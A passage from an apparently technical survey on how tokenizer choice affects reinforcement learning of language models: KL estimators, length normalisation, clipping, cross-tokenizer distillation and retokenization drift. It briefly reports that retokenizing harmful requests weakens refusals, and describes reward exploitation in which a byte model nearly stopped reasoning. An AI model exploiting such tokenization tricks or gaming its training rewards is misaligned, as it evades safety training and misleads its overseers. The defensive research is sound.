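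Real vocabularies offer many tokenizations of each string, and the second term is never negative. The penalty can therefore charge for a change that no reader sees. Suppose the reference writes *The* as one token 99% of the time and as *T* + *he* 1% of the time, while the policy has come to use each half of the time. The charge is

0.5 log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61 nats

although the text is identical. With β = 0.04 and a summed penalty, this costs as much as 0.065 units of reward. A trainer cannot easily leave the second term out, since P(x) is a sum over exponentially many tokenizations and is intractable to compute exactly in general.

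Vieira and colleagues consider a model that writes a canonical sequence with probability Z. They prove that removing its non-canonical sequences and rescaling the rest brings the model closer to any canonical target by exactly −log Z. The KL divergence of the resulting model from the original is also −log Z. In Dong and Qin's rollouts on word problems, about 97% of responses were canonical. If a policy started there and only stopped writing non-canonical sequences, its KL divergence from the starting policy would be about 0.03 nats per response, which is negligible.

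The KL penalty is much larger for a shift in the other direction, toward tokenizations the reference rarely uses. If the reference writes a string in some odd tokenization only once in a million times, a policy that always uses this tokenization adds 13.8 nats to its KL divergence from that string alone. The penalty therefore gives some protection against a policy that earns reward through strange token sequences, but not against attacks that search for such sequences without a KL penalty.

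The protection depends on computing the penalty on the tokens that the policy sampled. Suppose the trainer in the example keeps only the text and encodes it again. Both versions of the word then become the single token *The*, whose log-ratio is log(0.5/0.99) = −0.68. A penalty that sums log-ratios would now be negative and reward the policy for the drift. Dong and Qin have measured the effect of re-encoding on whole updates.

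### What a change of tokenization does to the model

The tokenization term would matter more in a model trained on randomly varied tokenizations, which some researchers propose for robustness. Wolf and colleagues prove that varying the tokenization of the text to be predicted raises the lowest attainable loss by the entropy of the random tokenizer. The best model then matches the distribution of the tokenizer's random choices, and they found that models trained this way write more non-canonical tokens. Varying only the tokenization of the prompt leaves the optimum unchanged, because the model still has to predict canonical tokens.

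To measure the effect of a single split, they also replaced one token at a time in twenty sentences with two tokens that spell the same text, and recorded how well OLMo-2-7B, an open model, then predicted a fixed continuation. Over 526 possible splits, the median change in the continuation's negative log-probability was a small increase of 0.11 nats. About 39% of splits made the continuation more likely, but the worst raised its negative log-probability by 4.02 nats. Further splits made prediction harder in every sentence the researchers tracked, at rates that varied a good deal between sentences.

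These figures concern a single model. The KL between a policy and its reference changes only if the two respond differently to the same odd prefix, which they may well do because RL trains only the policy. The penalty applies only to the prompts used in training, which the encoder normally tokenizes canonically, so it does not directly limit what the policy does with a retokenized prompt.

That gap matters for safety training because, as earlier work found, retokenizing a harmful request without changing its text can make a model less likely to refuse it. Wolf and colleagues traced the effect to a weakened internal signal for refusal, and restored refusals by adding the signal back. They then trained models to respond to retokenized prompts as they do to canonically tokenized ones. This made three model families more robust to the attack but somewhat reduced their benchmark accuracy. The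 training data had to include harmful prompts, because with benign prompts alone the attack's success rate on OLMo-2-7B fell only from 40% to 31.5%.

### Totals, averages and bytes

Suppose RL has changed a policy by 12 nats over a 400-byte response, which is 100 tokens long under one tokenizer and 160 under another.

| | 100 tokens | 160 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Total KL (nats) | 12 | 12 |
| KL per token | 0.12 | 0.075 |
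| KL per byte | 0.03 | 0.03 |

A trainer that adjusts β to hold the KL at 0.1 nats per token would raise β in the first case and lower it in the second. Similarly, if the trainer subtracts the average KL per token from a single reward for the whole response, a given β is 1.6 times as strong under the coarser tokenizer.

GRPO avoids this particular problem because it divides both the reward term and the KL term by the response length. If a tokenizer splits the same response into 160 tokens instead of 100, both terms shrink by the same factor, so their relative weight does not change, as long as the summed KL estimate does not depend on how the text is split.

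*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) recommends KL per byte for comparing models with different tokenizers, and KL per token only for models that share a tokenizer. The paper compares 1,018 models on 10,000 texts that average 972.3 bytes. It estimates the KL between two models as half the variance, across texts, of the difference in their log-probabilities. At the average text length, a KL of 1,000 nats per text is 1.028 nats per byte, or 1.484 bits per byte.

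DeepSeek's 7B chat model lies 0.364 bits per byte from its base model, and one light fine-tune of Llama 3 8B lies 0.010 bits per byte from its base. The example of 12 nats over 400 bytes is 0.043 bits per byte, which falls between the two. This comparison is only rough, because the two models' distances come from a fixed collection of texts, while an RL penalty uses text that the policy itself writes.

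A developer who moves a training recipe to a model with another tokenizer could also tune β to reach a target KL per byte. This would correct for the number of tokens, but not for any penalty on how the policy tokenizes a given text, which would be included in the 12 nats.

### Estimating the KL from one sample

The KL above is an exact average over every response the policy could write, but a trainer has to estimate it from sampled responses. The simplest estimate, k1, sums the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) over the tokens in a sampled response. Splitting a token does not change k1, because the log-probabilities of the pieces add up to that of the whole token.

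GRPO's per-token KL estimate, known as k3, is r − 1 − log r with r = π_ref/π, and its sum over a text depends on how the tokenizer splits that text. If the reference model gives a token e^0.4 ≈ 1.49 times the policy's probability, k3 is 0.092. If the tokenizer instead splits the same text into two tokens with a log-ratio of 0.2 each, the two k3 values add up to 0.043. For small differences, k3 is roughly half the square of the log-ratio, so splitting the difference evenly across n tokens divides the total by about n.

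On average, the finer tokenizer does not weaken the KL penalty. Suppose a policy must choose between the words *The*, *This* and *A*. One tokenizer has a token for each word, while the other splits *The* into *Th* + *e* and *This* into *Th* + *is*.

| Word | Policy | Reference | k3 for the whole word | k3 summed over the pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The* | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.307 | 0.140 |
| *This* | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.167 |
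| *A* | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| Average under the policy | | | 0.173 | 0.173 |

The split moves part of the penalty from *The* to *This*. The reference and the policy give *This* the same probability, but the reference is more likely to begin with *Th* and less likely to continue with *is*, and k3 is positive for both differences. The averages agree because the term k3 adds to the log ratio, r − 1, averages to zero at every step. Since r = π_ref/π, its average under π is the sum of the reference's probabilities, which is 1.

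*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) shows that k3 can nevertheless have very high, even unbounded, variance. The paper proposes computing the exact KL over the vocabulary at each sampled position, which gives an estimate that is correct on average and never has higher variance than k1. In experiments tuning GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, this estimator made training more stable and more often achieved the best reward for a given KL. A finer tokenizer would still distribute the penalty differently between responses, because each response would pass through different intermediate positions.

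### Why the gradients can disagree

Training uses the gradient of the KL penalty, and a correct estimate of the penalty can still have the wrong gradient. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) explain why in *A Comedy of Estimators*. A change in the weights affects the average penalty by changing both the estimate for each response and how often the policy samples that response. If a trainer puts the estimate into the loss, as GRPO does, automatic differentiation captures only the first effect. The policy gradient captures only the second if the trainer instead subtracts the estimate from the reward and treats it as a constant.

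For k1 the first effect averages to zero. As part of the reward, k1 therefore gives the correct gradient, while as part of the loss it adds nothing but noise. With k3 both placements give a biased gradient. In the loss, its expected gradient is

−E[ Σₜ rₜ ∇log π(oₜ | q, o₁ … oₜ₋₁) ]

At each position, this is the gradient of a KL divergence with the roles of the two models swapped, so its terms are weighted by the reference's probabilities. But the policy's probabilities still determine how often each position occurs, whereas the chain rule for the swapped divergence requires the reference's. The divergences at each position therefore do not sum to a divergence between strings, and their sum depends on the tokenizer. For the three words in the example, the sum is 0.173 when each word is a single token and 0.159 when the tokenizer splits *The* and *This*. GRPO's penalty thus has the same average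 value under both tokenizers, but its average gradient differs somewhat.

Shah and colleagues tested all four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, with responses of up to 1,024 tokens. Training was stable with k1 in the reward but collapsed with k3 in the reward. It was also stable with k3 in the loss, despite the bias. With k1 in the loss, Qwen became unstable at β = 0.1 and β = 1, and Llama became unstable at three of the four β values tested. Overall, the unbiased combination, k1 in the reward, produced models that did better on mathematics and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions.

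Putting k1 in the reward also helps when comparing tokenizers, because neither its sum nor its expected gradient depends on how the tokenizer splits a given text, apart from the penalty for changing tokenizations.

### How much each response counts

GRPO's division by response length keeps reward and penalty in proportion within a response, but it also determines how much each response counts in the batch. In *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), which uses RL to find large numbers of objects in images, a rollout that finds about 500 objects can exceed 30,000 tokens, while one that stops early may be a tenth as long. Under GRPO, each token of the short rollout receives ten times the weight, other things being equal. Early in training, short rollouts more often had positive advantages, so this weighting pushed the model toward finding fewer objects.

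Dividing by token count makes the relative weight of responses depend on the tokenizer, because a new tokenizer does not lengthen all text equally. Suppose two correct answers, one in prose and one in code, are each 400 bytes long and take 100 tokens under one tokenizer. If another tokenizer splits the prose into 100 tokens and the code into 160, the code answer loses 38% of its weight relative to the prose answer, although the text and the rewards are the same. If the new tokenizer instead lengthened every response by 60%, the division would shrink all gradients equally. Adam, the usual optimiser, would largely cancel this, since it scales its steps by the recent size of the gradients.

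Dr.GRPO and the method of Yang and colleagues both avoid dividing by response length. With either method, the reward gradient of a response is its advantage times the gradient of its whole log-probability, multiplied by a factor that all responses share. How the tokenizer splits a response therefore does not affect its weight relative to other responses, at least until clipping begins.

Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, proves that dividing by length can even turn an update against the reward. In his example, a policy has three possible responses to one prompt:

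| Response | Probability | Reward | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 0.1 | 0 | 100 |
| Short correct answer | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long correct answer | 0.8 | 1 | 100 |

Both correct answers have a positive advantage, but the short one is weighted a hundred times as heavily. Raising the short answer's score lowers the scores of the other two, and the long correct answer loses more than the wrong one because it is more probable. The expected update therefore makes the wrong answer slightly more likely.

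In this example, the update becomes harmful once each long response has more than about 32.7 times as many tokens as the short one. If the short response is one token under two tokenizers, but each long response is 25 tokens under the first and 40 under the second, the same texts and rewards produce a helpful update under the first tokenizer and a harmful one under the second.

Such cases need unusual conditions. A difference in length between right and wrong answers cannot reverse the update unless lengths also vary among the right answers or among the wrong ones, in a way that affects the gradient. The result also covers only the expected direction of a single step of plain gradient ascent. In a simulation of a longer process, training with length normalisation first lost reward, then recovered and overtook training without it.

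There is a more general conflict between having a correct gradient and being neutral toward length. Summing over tokens gives the correct gradient of the average reward, but a longer response contributes more terms. Dividing by length evens out the responses but biases the gradient. Schwab reports that Ding and colleagues (2026) studied when a method can have both properties, for different classes of policies and under explicit assumptions about what those policies can represent. Schwab adds that a biased gradient may still improve the reward. Even a rule that was neutral toward length in tokens would not be neutral in bytes, unless the tokenizer used the same number of tokens per byte for every kind of text.

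### Clipping

Clipping depends on the tokenizer more directly. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the usual limit ε as between 0.1 and 0.2. Suppose ε = 0.2 and the log-probability of a word in a rollout with a positive advantage has risen by 0.3. If the word is a single token, its ratio is e^0.3 ≈ 1.35, which is above the limit of 1.2, so clipping removes its gradient. If the tokenizer splits the word into two tokens and the rise is shared equally, each has a ratio of e^0.15 ≈ 1.16 and keeps its gradient. With ε = 0.1, the word would have to be split into at least four tokens to avoid clipping.

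Clipping allows a word's probability to grow most when the change is split evenly between its tokens. The later tokens of a word are often nearly certain once the first has appeared, and a probability cannot rise above 1. If *he* already has a probability of 0.95 after *T*, it can grow only by a factor of 1.05. The probability of the whole word can then grow by a factor of 1.26 before *T* reaches the clipping limit, which is little more than the 1.2 allowed for a single token and well below the 1.44 allowed when two tokens change evenly. A finer tokenizer therefore loosens clipping most when it divides a choice into several uncertain steps, and has little effect when the first token nearly determines the rest of the word.

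Some methods clip whole responses instead. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) uses the ratio

s = (π(o) / π_old(o))^(1/|o|)

where π_old is the policy that sampled the response o. *Grounding-Aware Judge Reward Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Domain Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026), which applies GSPO to the detection of faked faces, explains the exponent. Without it, a few tokens could swing the ratio wildly, and responses of different lengths would need different limits.

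GSPO still depends on the tokenizer because the number of tokens remains in the exponent. Suppose the log-probability of a whole response has risen by 0.04, and one tokenizer splits the response into 100 tokens while another splits it into 160. The average rise per token is 0.0004 under the first tokenizer and 0.00025 under the second, so a limit of 0.0003 would clip the response only under the first. Limits of this size are realistic. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) puts GSPO's limit at around 0.0001, compared with around 0.1 for GRPO.

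The same paper points out that averaged log-ratios vary less in longer sequences, and proposes a limit that tightens roughly as 1/√t, where t is the number of tokens. This suits text that is actually longer, where each new token adds some variation of its own, but it only partly corrects for a finer tokenizer. Splitting the same text into 1.6 times as many tokens divides the average log-ratio by 1.6, while the limit tightens by a factor of about 1.26. Dividing the total log-ratio by the number of bytes would give the same result for both tokenizations.

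None of these works reports an RL run that changes only the tokenizer and keeps the KL coefficient fixed. Shah and colleagues used the same values of β for Qwen and Llama, which have different tokenizers, but the two models also differ in training data, architecture and starting ability. The size of these effects in real RL is therefore unknown. The nearest practical test comes from distillation in which the policy and the model it has to match use different tokenizers.

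### When the two models have different tokenizers

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes responses and a stronger teacher model scores each token. The student then learns to reduce its KL divergence from the teacher. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation* that this is a form of KL-constrained RL in which the teacher supplies a reward for each token.

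In ordinary RL, the policy and the reference model normally share a tokenizer, but a teacher from another model family may use a different one. In that case, the KL over strings is still defined, but the per-token KL is not, because the models assign probabilities to different sets of tokens and may split the same text at different places.

The simplest fix is to compare the teacher and student only on tokens that cover the same text in both tokenizations. In *SimpleOPD* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026), the teacher encodes the student's text with its own tokenizer, and a student token receives a teacher score only if some teacher token starts and ends at the same characters. The advantage is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, and tokens without a match get an advantage of zero. The trainer then applies PPO's clipping with a limit of 0.2.

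This raised the score of one student, Intern-S2-Preview, from 34.0 to 55.2 on a test of mathematical proofs. But alignment alone was not enough, because the teacher tended to produce very long reasoning, and direct distillation lengthened the student's responses until many hit the length limit. Ignoring the teacher's signal on the tokens that end a response helped only partly. A KL penalty toward the student's starting point, with a coefficient of 0.5, reduced the cut-offs to almost zero. This penalty raises no tokenizer problem because it compares two versions of the student, which use the same tokens.

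Ignoring the unmatched tokens loses less than the overlap between vocabularies would suggest. Hou and colleagues studied three pairs of models whose vocabularies overlapped by only 39% to 65%, but between 86% and 97% of the tokens that the students generated matched a teacher token exactly. At those positions, the shared tokens carried about 99% or more of the probability in both models. The pair with the least overlap had the most matches. Most of the differences between the vocabularies evidently lie in tokens that these models seldom use.

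They then tried to use the remaining text as well. For each stretch where the boundaries differ, they multiplied the token probabilities on each side, which by the chain rule gives the probability of the same text along each tokenization. They then penalised the squared difference between the logarithms of the two products. Adding this penalty lowered average accuracy in all 18 settings, by 0.27 to 1.20 points. The gradients from these stretches agreed weakly with those from the matched tokens or opposed them, and grew relative to them during training. This is evidence against this particular loss, but because a squared difference is not a KL divergence, it does not show that the unmatched text is useless for training.

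Byte-prefix marginalization recovers a full distribution instead. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization*, translate the teacher's probabilities into the student's vocabulary as follows:

1. For each teacher token, find the longest student token whose bytes form its beginning.
2. Add up the probabilities of all teacher tokens that lead to the same student token. In one of their examples, teacher tokens with probabilities of 0.17 and 0.09 both begin with the student's *bell*, which therefore receives 0.26.
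3. Put any probability that has no match into a separate remainder, so that the total stays at 1.

If the student is partway through a teacher token, the method counts only the teacher tokens that fit the bytes already written. If one student token covers several teacher tokens, the method multiplies the teacher's probabilities for those tokens. For example, the marker that closes the student's reasoning is one token for the student and three for the teacher. Without the multiplication, the teacher would seem to give this marker almost no probability, and the student would learn never to stop reasoning.

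Wang and colleagues prove that the translation is exact except where a student token spans several teacher tokens, which happens at less than 1% of positions. The proof assumes that the student always produces the longest token that fits. BPE does not always do this (GPT-2 splits *Thing* into *T* + *hing*), so the proof applies to an idealised tokenizer.

They trained Qwen3.5-2B with three different teachers on 20,000 math and programming problems. The table gives average accuracy over six benchmarks, in percent. The untrained student scored 24.7.

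| Method | Qwen3-32B as teacher | GLM-Z1-9B as teacher | MiniMax-M2.7 as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ULD | 25.1 | 34.2 | 32.8 |
| GOLD | 29.7 | 33.0 | 27.5 |
| SimCT | 35.3 | 26.3 | 25.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's text | 33.8 | 34.9 | 26.4 |
| Byte-prefix marginalization | 39.0 | 41.5 | 38.7 |

ULD sorts both models' probabilities and matches them by rank, regardless of which tokens they belong to. GOLD compares shared tokens directly and matches the rest by rank. SimCT compares short continuations that both tokenizers can express.

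Byte-prefix marginalization's lead of 3.7 to 6.6 points uses the best of three versions, each minimising a different divergence. With the default divergence, the lead over the best rival falls to 0.5, 3.7 and 1.0 points. With a version of reverse KL, the direction that RL penalties normally use, the student of MiniMax-M2.7 scored 28.5, below ULD. For that teacher, the choice of divergence mattered more than the choice between byte-prefix marginalization and ULD.

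A difference between tokenizers can damage the text a model writes. In the run with GLM-Z1-9B and the default divergence, programming ability first rose and then collapsed, with the share of programs that passed their tests falling from 49% to 9%. Mathematics was unaffected. The programs still looked like valid code, but they had errors in the indentation, which carries meaning in languages such as Python. Tokenizers have different tokens for runs of spaces, so the student learned how far to indent from teacher probabilities that partly reflected how the teacher's own tokenizer divides up spaces.

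Wang and colleagues removed the teacher's signal wherever the student's token consisted only of spaces or tabs, about 3.5% of the aligned positions in code. This prevented the collapse, and the final model's rate of indentation errors in whole blocks of code was zero, compared with 84% without the change. Removing the signal from an equal number of other positions, chosen at random, did not prevent the collapse.

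## Experiments that compare tokenizers, and what they imply for reinforcement learning

Released models differ in much more than their tokenizers, so several groups have trained sets of models that are nearly identical apart from the tokenizer. None of these models went through RL. Comparing them shows how a tokenizer affects the policy that RL would start from, but any conclusion about RL itself is an inference.

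### Models alike in all but the tokenizer

Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026), in *TokSuite*, trained fourteen models, each with a different existing tokenizer. The vocabularies range from 259 tokens for ByT5, which reads single bytes, to over 256,000. The models share an architecture, with about a billion parameters outside the token tables, and each was trained on about 100 billion tokens from the same corpus in five languages. Tokens shared between vocabularies started from the same vectors. The amount of text differed, however, because 100 billion tokens are about 100 GB for ByT5 and 471 GB for Gemma 2's tokenizer.

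The test consisted of easy questions that native speakers had altered with changes such as typos, missing accents and unusual Unicode characters. The model with the TokenMonster tokenizer, which has an English-only vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, lost 17% of its accuracy on average. The other thirteen models lost between 22% and 27%. ByT5 and XGLM both lost 22%, although XGLM's vocabulary is about a thousand times as large. Aya, whose vocabulary is similar in size to XGLM's, lost 26%. Vocabulary size evidently does not explain the ranking. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that TokenMonster did well because it splits a given word more consistently, although its model was also less accurate on the unaltered questions.

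Robustness to misspelled prompts is only indirectly relevant to RL, because exploration depends on what the model writes. Bits per byte is a more relevant measure. It is the number of bits a model needs to encode a text divided by the text's length in bytes, so it is lower when the model gives the text a higher probability.

In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) used this measure on 123 models with 54 tokenizers. In the main comparison, each model had 1.27 billion parameters and was trained on 9.2 billion tokens. The tokenizers differed in their algorithm, in how they divide text before merging, in how they encode characters, and in the data used to build them. For all 31 languages, results varied more between tokenizers than between runs with different random seeds. The variation between tokenizers was largest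 for Chinese, with a standard deviation of 0.062 bits per byte. In 25 comparisons that changed one design choice at a time, building the tokenizer on English text alone changed the average over languages the most, by 0.039 bits per byte.

A difference of only 0.039 bits per byte adds up to 15.6 bits over 400 bytes, so the weaker model gives the same text a probability tens of thousands of times lower.

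All 54 vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens, so the study provides no evidence about the effect of vocabulary size. It does show that adding tokens for a language can make a model worse at predicting text in that language. When the researchers gave Tamil the largest share of the tokenizer's training data, the model's bits per byte on Tamil rose by 0.267, or by 0.14 if the model read no document twice. They suspect that the model saw too little Tamil to learn the added tokens, which would make those tokens a milder case of under-trained tokens.

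*Byte Language Models* (2026) compares vocabularies of 256 and 49,152 tokens. The byte models reached fewer bits per byte than the subword models at the same number of parameters, but the subword models did better for the same amount of computation. The byte models also used two extra training techniques, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of vocabulary.

### Bits per byte and the chance of a reward

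A verifier rewards a correct outcome, not an exact text. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, argue that bits per byte is a poor guide to task performance when tokenizers differ. They begin with models that have learned nothing and give every token the same probability. Such a model scores

bits per byte = tokens per byte × log₂ N

where N is the vocabulary size. With single bytes this is 8. With 32,768 tokens that average four bytes each, it is 15/4 = 3.75. For BPE tokenizers on English web text, the lowest value came at about 24,000 tokens, compared with 504 for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian. One vocabulary can therefore score better than another before training has begun. Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no alternative metric can avoid this without giving up some other desirable property, such as giving identical predictions identical scores.

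They then reanalysed released models with 85 tokenizers. The models all have 24 layers and were trained on the same documents in the same order, but they range from 0.98 to 1.60 billion parameters because their token tables differ in size. If fewer bits per byte meant better performance, the two would have a strong negative correlation. The correlation was only −0.30 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, −0.28 and −0.22 on two programming tests, and +0.02 on a grammar test. Noise may partly explain these weak correlations, since scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much between tokenizers as between repeated runs. But the grammar test had the least noise and the weakest correlation.

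On multiple-choice questions, the bits needed to encode a correct answer include those for giving any of the listed options and those for picking the right one. Across 49 models, including those of Altıntaş and colleagues, most of the difference between tokenizers was in the first part, which accuracy doesn't measure. That part may still matter in RL, because a policy gets no reward for an answer that the verifier cannot parse. A tokenizer might therefore affect how soon a policy gets its first rewards without affecting how well it reasons.

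### Tokens for numbers

Arithmetic is a cleaner test of how much text each token should cover. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained small models from scratch to add three-digit numbers. They separately varied whether numbers in the question and the answer were written as one token or as three single-digit tokens. The vocabulary had 1,003 entries in every condition.

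The choice of output tokens mainly affected how reliably training succeeded. Models that answered in digit tokens learned quickly and reliably, whether they read the question as digits or as whole numbers, while models that answered in whole-number tokens often failed to converge. The gap was smaller among the best checkpoints. Those that read digits and wrote whole numbers got 98.9% right, and those that did the reverse got 98.6%. Only those that used whole numbers for both fell clearly behind, at 85.3%.

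Two other experiments favour smaller steps. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a model trained on six-digit addition learned useful features of numbers, such as their remainders when divided by 2, 5 and 10, if its tokens covered three digits but not if each number was a single token. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) reports that a byte-level model learned better from predicting the next byte than the next subword.

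These results come from next-token training, and Baeumel and colleagues do not cover RL with outcome rewards. One advantage they describe, partial credit for correct digits, would disappear with outcome rewards. If the answer is 578, supervised training gives 577 credit for two correct digits because each digit has its own loss. An outcome reward gives 577 no credit, and a policy that picks valid numbers at random finds 578 on average once in 1,000 tries under either scheme.

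Once the policy finds the answer, the number of tokens in it affects the update. If the policy starts out uniform and every token score can move freely, a small training step of size η on a correct answer with an advantage of 1 raises the answer's log-probability by about 2.7η when the answer is three single-digit tokens and by about 1.0η when it is one token. GRPO divides by response length, which reduces the first figure to 0.9η, so the benefit of using digits depends on how the trainer weights responses.

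### When a string gets its own token

The clearest way vocabulary design affects exploration is by changing the probability of individual strings. In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) estimated how much more probable a string becomes when it has its own token. They relied on the fact that BPE adds merges in order and stops at an arbitrary point. Strings just before and after this cutoff are similar, so a sudden jump in probability there measures the effect of the token itself. They estimated the jump from about 5,000 strings around the cutoff. Simply comparing strings inside and outside the vocabulary would be misleading, because tokenizers select frequent strings.

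In a model with 57 million parameters and a vocabulary of 32,000, strings just inside the cutoff had an average log-probability of −7.72, and those just outside had −10.60. The difference of 2.88 nats is a factor of about 17 in probability. With 850 million parameters, the difference was about 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7. The effect was weaker with a vocabulary of 8,000 and similar at 32,000 and 128,000. After an early drop, the effect grew during training, although a perfect model would not show it.

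What this means for RL is an inference, since Lesci and colleagues did not train any model with RL. GRPO can reinforce a string only if some rollout contains it. If each rollout contains the string with probability p, a group of eight contains it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)⁸

The table assumes that the measured factors also apply to p.

| Chance per rollout without its own token | Group of 8, without its own token | Group of 8, own token (factor 2.7) | Group of 8, own token (factor 17) |
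|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 2.1% | 12.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 19.7% | 77.5% |

A string with a starting chance of 0.1% per rollout turns up in one in 125 groups if it lacks its own token. If it has its own token, it turns up in one in 47 groups or one in 8, depending on the factor by which the token raises its chance. The tokenizer hardly matters for likely strings, because a string with a 30% chance per rollout already appears in 94% of groups. The arithmetic is the same whether the string starts a useful line of reasoning or is one that a reward model overrates.

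The estimates apply to strings near the cutoff, which are fairly rare. A common word like *wait* has its own token in almost any large vocabulary, so choosing between two such vocabularies would not affect it in this way. The factors are also averages over contexts where the string occurs in text, which may differ from the contexts where it would earn a reward. The size of the effect is unknown for models much larger than 850 million parameters.

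### Larger actions with the same vocabulary

A vocabulary with longer tokens lets the policy produce more text per action. Some RL experiments imitate this by treating several tokens as one action. *MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) does this with PPO. The policy still samples one token at a time, but the trainer groups consecutive tokens, for example five at a time, into a "macro action". It multiplies their probabilities and computes one advantage and one clipped ratio for the group.

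The table shows average reward-model scores for two sizes of Gemma.

| Task | 2B, PPO | 2B, macro actions | 7B, PPO | 7B, macro actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.84 | 1.41 | 1.90 | 2.47 |
| Dialogue | 1.31 | 1.55 | 1.05 | 1.24 |
| Question answering | −0.62 | −0.60 | −0.61 | −0.56 |

Training with macro actions matched ordinary PPO's scores 1.7 to 2 times as fast. Human judges preferred its summaries in 74% of comparisons for the smaller model and 69% for the larger, based on 50 examples for each model. The gains extended to programming, where the reward came from a compiler instead of a reward model. The 7B model solved 9.5% of test problems on the first attempt, up from 7.0%.

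The best group size depended on the judge. For summaries, the reward model gave its highest scores when the whole response was one action, while GPT-4 favoured groups of five tokens. Treating the whole response as one action may have helped the policy exploit the reward model. But GPT-4 agreed with the human judges in only 58% to 64% of comparisons, so its preference for the smaller groups is weak evidence.

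Chai and colleagues credit the faster learning to the shorter chain of actions between a choice and its reward. They also found smaller advantages during training, which suggests less noisy updates. GRPO already gives every token in a response the same advantage, so there is less reason to expect grouping to help it in this way. Looser clipping cannot explain the faster learning, because grouping makes clipping tighter. With ε = 0.2, the probability of a token clipped on its own can grow by a factor of 1.2 before clipping applies, but five tokens in a group share that factor, which leaves about 1.037 each.

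*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives conditions under which the size of an action does not affect a policy's expected reward. The finer description must lose no information, the rewards and stopping rules must be identical, and later rewards must count as much as earlier ones. Under these conditions, any gain from grouping tokens into larger actions must come from how the trainer estimates and limits its updates. Grouping can also make those updates worse. *AcceRL* (2026), a system for training robot-control models, clips each token separately because multiplying probabilities over a whole chunk often made training numerically unstable, and because one outlying token could remove the gradient of the entire chunk.

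Chai and colleagues' work on macro actions does not test tokenizers, because both of their methods start from the same model with the same vocabulary. A given response therefore has the same initial probability under both methods. A different tokenizer would change those probabilities through pretraining, before RL began.

### Training byte-level models after pretraining

Nobody appears to have published results from training a byte-level language model with online RL, in which the model keeps generating new responses as it learns. *Bolmo* (2025) converts a subword model to bytes and avoids the need for such a run by adding the weight changes that post-training had made to a subword model. *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses RL for a different purpose, learning where to place token boundaries during pretraining.

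In the closest case, *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) cut the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B from 248,320 entries to 384 and continued training for about 1,430 GPU-hours. The resulting byte model scored 93.6% on 500 MATH problems, against 92.8% for the original, when neither used extended reasoning. But 46% of the byte model's answers contained repetition. To reduce this, they sampled 61,600 responses from the model and applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model.

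After DPO, the share of responses that repeated themselves or ran into the length limit fell from 11.9% to 7.7%, but accuracy on 300 GSM8K problems also fell, from 97.7% to 80.7%. With fine-tuning on the model's own clean samples before DPO, accuracy was 92.7%. A third round cut bad responses to 0.2%, largely because the model had almost stopped reasoning, with fewer than 60 characters of reasoning in 211 of 252 answers. Training had exploited the selection rule, which favoured the shortest correct responses.

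A subword model could have the same problem, and Zhang and colleagues did not put the original model through the same steps. Other problems do come from the small vocabulary. Random sampling can produce byte sequences that are not valid text, so their decoder blocks illegal bytes. Penalties on repeated tokens also fail, presumably because ordinary text constantly reuses the same few bytes. Each step also produces only a third to a fifth as much text, so rollouts would take much longer.

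### The missing experiment

A direct test would cut off one ordered list of BPE merges at different points to make vocabularies of, say, 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Researchers would pretrain a model with each vocabulary on the same text, then train all three with the same RL setup and several random seeds. They would need to set length limits in bytes, match the KL penalty per byte and control for clipping, because otherwise the tokenizer would change the training algorithm as well as the actions.

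If the effect that Lesci and colleagues measured carries over to RL, the policy with the 32,000-token vocabulary should be quicker to produce strings that have their own token in that vocabulary but not in the 8,000-token one. Strings with their own token in both vocabularies should show little difference. Running the test with both a verifier and a reward model would show whether the tokenizer also affects how soon a policy finds outputs that score well without being good. A similar pair of runs could vary only the tokens for numbers.

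The main obstacle to comparing tokenizers in reinforcement learning is that models differ in starting ability, and a policy that begins with more correct answers has more to learn from. The models of Altıntaş and colleagues are public, but they performed so inconsistently on coding and mathematics that the benchmark includes only elementary arithmetic from those areas. Qwen3.8-27B and its byte version start with almost equal ability in mathematics, but Zhang and colleagues have not released the byte model's weights. Dong and Qin avoid the problem by keeping one model and changing how the trainer tokenizes its rollouts, but this leaves the vocabulary unchanged.

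## Experiments that change the tokens but keep the text

A trainer can compute its loss on different tokens from those the policy sampled, even though the vocabulary, text and reward stay the same. This is a bug in training systems, but researchers can also use it as an experiment by taking one model and one set of rollouts, changing only the tokenization, and seeing how the update changes.

### How drift arises

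In October 2025, vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, written with the Microsoft Research team behind the training framework Agent Lightning, gave the bug its name. It arises in four steps:

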